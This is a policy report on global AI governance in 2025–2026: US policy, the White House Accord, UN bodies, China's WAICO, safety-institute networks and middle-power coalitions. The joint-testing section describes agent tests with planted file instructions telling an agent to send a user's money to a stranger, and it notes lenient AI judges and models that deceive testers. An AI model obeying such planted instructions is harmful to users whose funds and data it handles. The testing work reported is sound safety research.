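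Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, rather than merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Approving such deals adds little to American influence.

### Why the United States could endorse the New Delhi text

Kratsios repeated, "We totally reject global governance of AI", at the summit whose declaration his government endorsed. The two positions are compatible because the declaration gives no international body any authority and is mostly about spreading the use of AI, which was also Kratsios's subject. He called the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact "clearly a positive development", although he suspected the change was mainly cosmetic.

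In the same speech, however, he told governments not to join international efforts that are "purely symbolic". That description fits the declaration well, since it mostly takes note of other people's projects. The administration seems to tolerate symbolic efforts when they suit it.

The Trump administration opposes putting an international body in charge of AI, but it has still been willing to make agreements with other governments. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added, Nextgov reported, that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. They had not yet decided. Trump had also agreed with Xi to improve communication about AI risks.

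### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement about the companies' own models. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allowed.

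The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop it from hacking into systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
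- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The accord is itself a joint AI safety commitment, and parts of it are more demanding than the commitment companies made in Seoul. Companies already use outside auditors and board committees in corporate finance because managers are poor judges of their own accounts.

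The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and told journalists he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Business Standard notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or require any particular method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient evaluator and still comply. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

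The accord fits the administration's preference for national measures better than its preference for sector-by-sector rules. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and explain chemistry, and its most dangerous abilities may appear in the laboratory before any sector's regulator sees it. The accord's four layers apply to the model whatever its eventual use. So does an executive order that Trump had signed in June 2026, which asks companies to let the federal government review models for security risks before release. Both measures suggest that the administration had come to see a need for some checks on frontier models themselves.

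### Whether leading removes a shared danger

A country can lead in AI and still be harmed by the AI it builds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in September 2025 that researchers do not know how to design AI that will reliably follow human instructions. If he is right, the leading country may well be the first to build a model it cannot control, and being ahead of China will not help it then. Russia's representative said at the same meeting that a race without matching work on safety could threaten humanity's future. Russia has an obvious interest in slowing the leaders, but its warning could still be right.

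One American reply is that the danger is exaggerated. Kratsios told the Council that "ideological fixations", including "so-called existential risk", were obstacles to progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also links the administration's rejection of global rules to its doubts about large-scale risk. The Accord makes this reply harder to defend because it calls on companies to watch for models that break into other people's systems.

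The better reply is that the leading country sees new dangers first and can prepare for them. The White House's Action Plan includes evaluating frontier models for national security risks, investing in biosecurity and researching how to control AI. Some supporters argue that a lead gives the United States more time for such work. If American testers discover that a model can find serious flaws in banking software, they can warn the banks before a foreign model reaches the same level. Such warnings would be valuable, but they would work better if other governments shared their findings too, and they would not make a foreign developer more careful.

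### Whether the rules would be as costly as Washington fears

UN officials deny proposing central control. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that regulation would remain with sovereign states and that the UN's new bodies would be "platforms for international cooperation", according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Some of Kratsios's admirers thought he had defeated a very different plan. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy, although the UN had no power to do so.

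Vance's examples have a similar weakness. The GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act are European laws, and US companies doing business in Europe would have to obey them even if the United States stayed out of every UN discussion on AI.

The administration can answer that voluntary texts often become law. Governments may agree to a principle, quote it in guidance, and then write it into a statute that binds American companies. The Accord's sentence about future laws shows how this might happen, and a government that would oppose the eventual law can reasonably object to the principle early. But the same sentence weakens the claim about cost. The six companies have already accepted internal controls and outside audits. If other countries required the same of their developers, the American companies would face few new duties, and their foreign competitors would lose the advantage of skipping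 those controls and audits.

### Whether absence leaves the field to China

In the Action Plan, the administration promised to use its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The plan, quoted here from ANSI (2025), which coordinates American technical standards, does not recommend withdrawing from these bodies. The law firm Steptoe reads it as a call for robust participation, because China might fill the gap if the US stepped back. The Atlantic Council welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies but criticised much else in the plan.

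The plan is more persuasive here than the speeches, because a delegate who takes part in negotiations can block a bad standard and has a better chance of improving global governance than one who rejects it altogether. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that his country supported a central role for the UN. Axios raised the possibility that after a disaster caused by AI, the United States might be outside the agreement on how to respond.

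American officials could reply that influence comes more from products than from meetings. If most of the world uses American systems, American engineers will settle many practical questions whatever a UN body recommends. This may well be true of chips, where the United States has a long lead. It is less certain for models, because anyone with suitable computers can download an open Chinese model and adapt it without permission from the US or Chinese government.

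### Whether national measures reach foreign developers

All six companies in the Accord are American. It does not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so a strict American audit will not protect anyone from a dangerous model trained in Hangzhou. The Seoul commitments at least included one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai.

The strongest reply is that the United States has other ways to affect foreign companies. Under the chip rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. According to Katten, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined capacity, and applies to the total across linked data centres. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a Chinese company cannot easily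 avoid it by renting through a foreign intermediary. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence.

Washington can therefore make foreign developers' training runs slower and more expensive, and perhaps delay a dangerous capability, without a treaty or a UN body. But a licence rule that limits how much computing power a company can rent does not control whether the company releases a model or how it tests one. A Chinese developer could comply with every American restriction and still publish a model that helps people make biological weapons.

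## The case for governance through the United Nations, and China's part in it

Supporters of governance through the UN want a forum in which every state has a seat, so that no state has to accept rules written by a rival. Beijing, for example, would hardly accept American rules on how Chinese companies test their models. China supports a UN role, but it is also setting up its own organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN, which raises doubts about how much it wants the UN to do.

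### Why every state should have a seat

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI does not stop at borders and that "no nation can fully grasp its implications on its own", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. The governments at Bletchley Park had already made the point about borders, but Guterres also raised a problem of knowledge. Most governments employ nobody who could test a frontier model, so they depend on what its developer, or the developer's government, chooses to tell them. He wanted countries to have facts they could trust and share.

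His other argument, made in Shanghai that July, is that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), published in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*, is the final report of an advisory body he set up in 2023. The body examined a sample of AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. A hospital in one of those 118 countries is as exposed to malicious software written with AI as a hospital in London, and probably less well defended.

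Supporters also want a standing body because its mandate would not change with the host. Each summit's host chose the guests, the title and much of the subject, which is partly why a series about safety produced a declaration about development. A standing body would still need money, though, and the United States has long been among the largest contributors to the UN's budget.

An agreement among the few countries that build frontier models could cover most of the danger without the other 180 or so, so these arguments do not quite prove that a universal body would be best. A universal forum matters more for winning consent than for covering the danger. Governments that had no part in writing a rule may see little reason to enforce it on data centres and companies in their own territory, and developers could then move there.

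### The scientific panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the Panel to a recommendation by Guterres's advisory body.

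The Panel's 40 members must publish a report every year that brings together and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. Their task does not include testing unreleased models or inspecting laboratories, so they depend on existing research, and companies do much of the research on frontier models themselves.

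Guterres recommended the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations but serve in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to take instructions from their governments. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

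The Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote. This time the United States asked for one, and members approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, so the result is clearer evidence of Washington's isolation than of enthusiasm for the Panel.

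The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The charge of regulation does not fit the Panel, whose scientists review research. The complaint about competence is also awkward, because the United States itself brought AI to the General Assembly in March 2024, under the previous president, and won the support of every member. The United States could make a better argument that scientific findings can provide a basis for rules, as the climate panel's reports did for climate treaties.

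Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Members who serve in a personal capacity can still have careers at home to protect. Britain's representative suggested that the members agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and then publish those procedures. That would at least let outsiders see whether the Panel had accepted a government's preferred view on its merits.

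### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair it. At its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, the Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, said that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He also wanted companies, researchers and civil society to take a real part alongside governments.

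The session gave the UN its first regular meeting on civilian AI open to all its members. It could not produce rules that bind states, because the Assembly had created a place for discussion and left regulation to national governments. One session is too little to judge the meetings by, but the co-chairs plan to coordinate with the Panel. If that works, ministers will debate policy from a shared account of the evidence, which largely did not happen at the summits after Seoul.

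### Company heads at the Security Council

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. Five of its 15 members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules for it (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune).

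Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and later a global system for warning of dangerous incidents. This order makes sense because nearly all states already belong to a treaty banning biological weapons and would give up little by extending the ban to AI. Verification would be much harder, because an inspector looking for forbidden work on a model might also see a company's trade secrets.

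Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. This weakens the common claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down, although a company acting alone may be able to do so only briefly.

These requests are a fairly good answer to the American complaint about the UN's core missions. If the leaders of two large American AI companies are right that AI threatens international security, it belongs on the Council's agenda. But companies have interests too, and Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. Vice President Vance had warned in Paris about large companies that ask for safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models, which customers can use but not download.

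Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argued the opposite to the Council. He thought the greater risk was that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. He said that when his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open model from China. His story shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders as well as attackers, but not that open models are safer overall, because attackers can download them too.

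The briefing committed no government to anything. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and an American veto would stop any binding decision by the Council.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's proposals date back to 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025, the same month as the American Action Plan, China issued its own plan at a conference in Shanghai. There, Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as described in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

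Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the ceremony. None of the major Western democracies joined. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

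Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The agreement is a treaty, so states must ratify it after signing. China's legislature did so on 6 November, in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is less certain whether the agreement is in force for everyone. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала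 соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but also as the date of the Russian government's decree, and may have confused the two.

WAICO thus has a firmer legal form than any of the summit declarations, but its known powers are limited. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) reported that the agreement covers the organisation's aims, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. It described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation whose members can still work with others and face no "unnecessary" restrictions on their AI development. The tasks it listed do not include testing models, inspecting laboratories or penalising members.

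### What China offers on access

WAICO's three priorities, as Xinhua describes them, are mostly about sharing technology. The first is for members to help poorer countries build their AI abilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, support its use across industry and encourage shared open-source projects. The third is to defend the UN Charter and support the UN's role and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

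These offers meet a real need. Kazakhstan's government expected membership to give it access to other countries' good practices and to narrow its technological gap, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Under the American export programme, countries would get some of the same benefits through separate deals with American suppliers. WAICO also gives its members a formal place in an organisation, though it is unclear how much influence they will have.

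Open models are the cheapest part of the offer for China to provide, and may be the most important. Once a developer has published a model, another million people can use it at almost no extra cost to the developer, and users abroad can keep running their copies even if relations with Beijing worsen. But they still need chips to run them. The American chip rule of November 2026 covers Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members, among other countries, and China cannot easily replace the most advanced American hardware.

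Some members also worry that safety measures will be used to restrict their access to AI. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council in September that governments must not let such measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of American export controls, and perhaps also of rules that would favour a few closed models. A government with this worry will look for a commercial motive in any safety proposal from Washington, and American policy has given it some reason to do so.

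### What China offers on safety

China includes safety in its plans. Xinhua's English translation of the 2025 plan, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by describing AI as both a possible "international public good" and a source of unprecedented risks. Most of its 13 points are on innovation, infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries. In the tenth, on safety, China called for timely risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, controls that vary with the level of risk, and the sharing of information about threats and emergencies.

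The list is sensible, and parts of it resemble what ministers proposed in Seoul. Unlike the ministers, however, China proposed no thresholds for severe risk, and its plan does not specify when a developer should stop. The plan also assigns no tasks or deadlines to any particular government or company.

WAICO's founders also included safety in its aims. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider cooperation and access, then the promotion of safe and ethical AI. Kazakhstan's summary mentions common approaches to safe development "exclusively" for civilian purposes, which leaves out military AI. The July 2026 conference in Shanghai produced two more action plans, one on development and one on ethical governance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high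 note* (2026).

Xi went a little further at the White House on 24 September, saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Bengio, who Roytburg says co-chaired the UN Panel, had told the Security Council something very similar a day earlier. The words matter because the civilian summits stopped mentioning the danger of losing control of AI after Seoul. But almost any government would share this aim, and Xi did not say how one country would know that another had met it.

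### China and a slowdown

Some calls for caution in 2026 were for slower AI development as well as testing. China's position on a slowdown is less clear than Trump suggested. Hours before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi's remarks afterwards did not confirm this. Keeping AI under human control might require slower development or only better engineering, and Xi did not say publicly which he favoured.

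Chinese policy suggests that Trump was roughly right. Beijing tells prospective members of WAICO that joining will not hold back their development. It also wants Washington to loosen its controls on advanced chips, which Roytburg listed among Xi's main requests that week. A government that wanted to slow its own industry would have little use for more chips. Still, this is an inference from China's actions. Even if China would not slow down alone, it might welcome a general slowdown that let it keep catching up.

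### Too slow and too broad

The UN has moved slowly. It set up an advisory body in October 2023 and held the first session of the Global Dialogue almost three years later. Four AI summits met in that time. The Panel's annual report may also be out of date when it is published, because companies may have replaced the models covered in the research that members read in the spring. And 193 governments could not decide together what to do about a dangerous model within the few hours that a serious incident might allow.

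The UN's agenda is also very wide. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in AI governance. China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". These are reasonable requests from countries that fear being left behind, but the Panel's 40 members have limited time, and every chapter they write on skills or infrastructure leaves less of it for studying models that deceive their testers. The civilian summits lost their language on dangerous models as more states joined, and the same could easily happen in a body that includes everyone.

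Supporters can answer that the quicker process has not achieved much either, since the Paris statement left out the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Governments could also have technical institutes test models and warn each other quickly, while the Panel establishes which findings are sound and shares them with governments that lack their own laboratories. The Panel's independence from any single government would then be useful, since Beijing and Washington may each dismiss warnings from the other's institutes.

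This reply is a sound defence of the Panel as a source of evidence, but a much weaker case for having the UN regulate frontier models. The UN would need speed, technical staff and American consent to do that, and it currently has none of them.

### Influence abroad and limits at home

Critics of China's role see its support for the UN as a way to gain influence while giving up little. WAICO is some evidence for this view. China proposed it, hosts it and holds the treaty's official documents, and Caixin Global linked it to Beijing's ambition to lead in setting global standards. Kazakhstan's summary lists common approaches to standards among its purposes, which is close to what the American administration fears from Chinese influence in international bodies. If China were content with the UN, it would also have less need for a separate organisation with nearly the same aims.

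Chinese officials say that WAICO supports the UN, and Guterres seems to accept this, having called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The UN's new bodies review evidence and hold discussions, so WAICO could complement them by training engineers and arranging projects. It could also compete with them if its members agreed on standards in Shanghai before bringing them to the UN.

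China's offers may have value even if China makes them to gain influence. The United States also seeks influence through its export programme, as do countries that host summits. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the rivalry as a choice between an open, development-minded path led by China and an American path built on export controls. Many governments will probably decline to choose. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and have now joined WAICO, whose terms let them keep working with anyone.

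China also restricts AI at home. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Much of this regulation concerns what models may output, and political control is one of its purposes, but it shows that Beijing is willing to make companies submit to checks before they offer a product. China is more open to criticism over its commitments to other states. It can change its domestic rules whenever it likes, and foreign governments have no right to see whether its companies follow them. It has not offered them that right in the 2025 plan or in WAICO's published aims.

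## The case for cooperation led by middle powers and technical institutes

The United States and China disagree about who should write rules for AI, and neither has offered to let foreign inspectors into its companies. Some officials and researchers think other countries can still do useful work. Some of this work is technical and attracts little interest from politicians, such as government scientists testing models together and agreeing on methods. Other supporters have a more political plan. They want middle powers (states with significant diplomatic or technical influence, other than the United States and China) to combine their money, computing power, markets or rules. The group might then win concessions from the leading developers that no single country could win.

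### The institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had planned in Seoul, began work on 21 November 2024 at a meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, the members called themselves technical organisations and said they hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). China had not joined by July 2026.

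There is some reason to expect a network of technical institutes to survive bad relations between governments. Testing a model doesn't require agreement on what to do about the results, so two governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count a model's mistakes. Institutes can also divide the work, since one with few hacking specialists may have excellent Farsi speakers.

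### Testing models together

The institutes have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no further exercises after July 2025.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This matters because models produce more harmful content in languages for which developers have little data. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and that both human annotators and an AI model graded the answers. Adan and colleagues note that in Kiswahili,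 models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). For the tests Singapore led, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. They also wrote mock tools that let an agent appear to move money or send a message without really doing so.

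Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction while doing them, such as a line in a file telling it to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. For example, an agent might have to post several tweets from a file, one of which contained a password.

Human annotators then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the time on average, and the smaller, open one about 23%. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that answers questions safely may behave much less safely when it has tools.

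The low scores reflect more than danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. Such execution failures occurred on about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. They said they cared more about improving the methods than about the scores.

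Their more useful finding was about automated grading. Evaluators increasingly use one AI model to judge another because it is quick and cheap. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and a second in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. For instance, when a task asked an agent to transfer money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as innocent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automated grading could therefore think a model safer than it is, especially in languages that developers have neglected. One institute could not easily have found this alone, because the work required annotators for nine languages.

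### Who ran the tests

Members' roles in the exercises were less equal than the membership list suggests. Adan and colleagues compared what each institute did and found that the leaders of every exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and accompanying tools for the third exercise, and annotated the Kiswahili results, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. Canada, a much richer country, was in a similar position, so money cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country chose its role.

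An institute that contributes tasks and translations to a joint test learns a good deal, but it may be unable to repeat the test when a company releases a new version. That could weaken any plan that relies on many countries testing models. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

American participation declined. The US institute helped lead the pilot, but it is not on the published list of participants in the multilingual exercise, although Adan and colleagues count it as taking part. It did not join the third exercise. The other nine members carried on, which is good evidence that this kind of work can continue without the United States. But they still needed models to test, and American companies build many of the best ones.

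### New names and a narrower purpose

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, saw this as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation and competition. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

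The new name did not make the institutes' tests less useful. Britain's institute kept looking for dangerous abilities, and in April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. But the network's purpose affects which tests its members develop together. They met in 2024 to advance AI safety, and by the end of 2025 they were committed instead to the science of measurement, which the British government presented largely as a way to build trust so that more people would use AI.

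The United States remained a member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI's work in the network should promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network is therefore more political than its technical name suggests. China could hardly join on those terms, even if the other members invited it.

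The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests. It advises them to define what they want to measure before they begin, consider whether a model has already seen the questions in training, and check a sample of automated grades against human ones. It also recommends trying hard to get a model's best performance before concluding that it cannot do something. This matters for safety because a model that fails a badly worded test may still do the task for a determined criminal.

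The guide leaves out most of the harder subjects, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also omits studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not, although ministers in Seoul had worried in 2024 about that kind of help with chemical and biological weapons. The members may cover these subjects later, and they planned to give particular attention to agents next.

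Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, called the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations of the AI Summit Series" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). She is probably right, but the summits' other results were modest, so this is limited praise.

### Scientific reports

Chinese participation has been easier to obtain in reviews of research than in testing. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned it, and UK AI Security Institute staff support the writers, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

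More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the report, published in February 2026 under Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China backed this edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

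The experts' independence makes this kind of cooperation possible. A government can support the review without agreeing to every sentence, and diplomats don't have to negotiate the wording of warnings. But that independence also lets governments ignore the findings with few consequences. The American refusal did not stop publication, but made it easier for officials in Washington to treat the report as other people's opinion.

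The Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research Priorities, which drew researchers from both the United States and China, had an even more limited aim. Scientists can agree on research priorities even when their governments agree on very little, because those priorities don't oblige any ministry or company to act. Finlay lists the Consensus and the International AI Safety Report among several efforts that have proceeded largely separately, and wants the UN's new meetings on AI to connect them.

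### Middle powers look for leverage

Tests and scientific reviews give governments better information, but they do not make a company delay a dangerous model. A middle power acting alone can do little to force a delay either. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, and together released 73 advanced models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

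In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers to work together so that the great powers could not coerce them one by one. Officials and experts who met in Ottawa that June applied the idea to AI. One policy adviser there said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not have the right chips to make such a demand. The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. That same week, however, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

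The European Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, has proposed that the EU start a "club" with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The members would share the cost of developing advanced AI and look for methods that the leading companies have neglected. The plan is mainly meant to give members access to powerful AI, and would help with safety only indirectly, by making them less dependent on foreign suppliers.

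On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

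The call restored much of what had disappeared from the summit declarations after Seoul. Governments with very different loyalties endorsed it, including Kazakhstan, a founding member of China's organisation in Shanghai, and close American allies such as Canada and Germany. Estonia and Latvia, which had stayed out of the military declaration in A Coruña seven months earlier, joined the call even though the United States did not.

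The main weakness is that the leaders called for "mandatory" tests without promising to pass laws requiring them. The call is not binding and does not specify thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Britain's absence was odd, since its government had said in April that it would work with other middle powers on AI security. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Britain was "noticeably absent" but could still take a leading role.

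Britain and France joined a similar effort on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron met remotely with governments and companies. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, endorsed a joint text. The companies agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. They also supported evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, with non-sensitive results listed in a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

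### A proposal to use market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr think voluntary promises by companies are not enough. In October 2026 they proposed a plan for middle powers, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The middle powers they have in mind are India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU.

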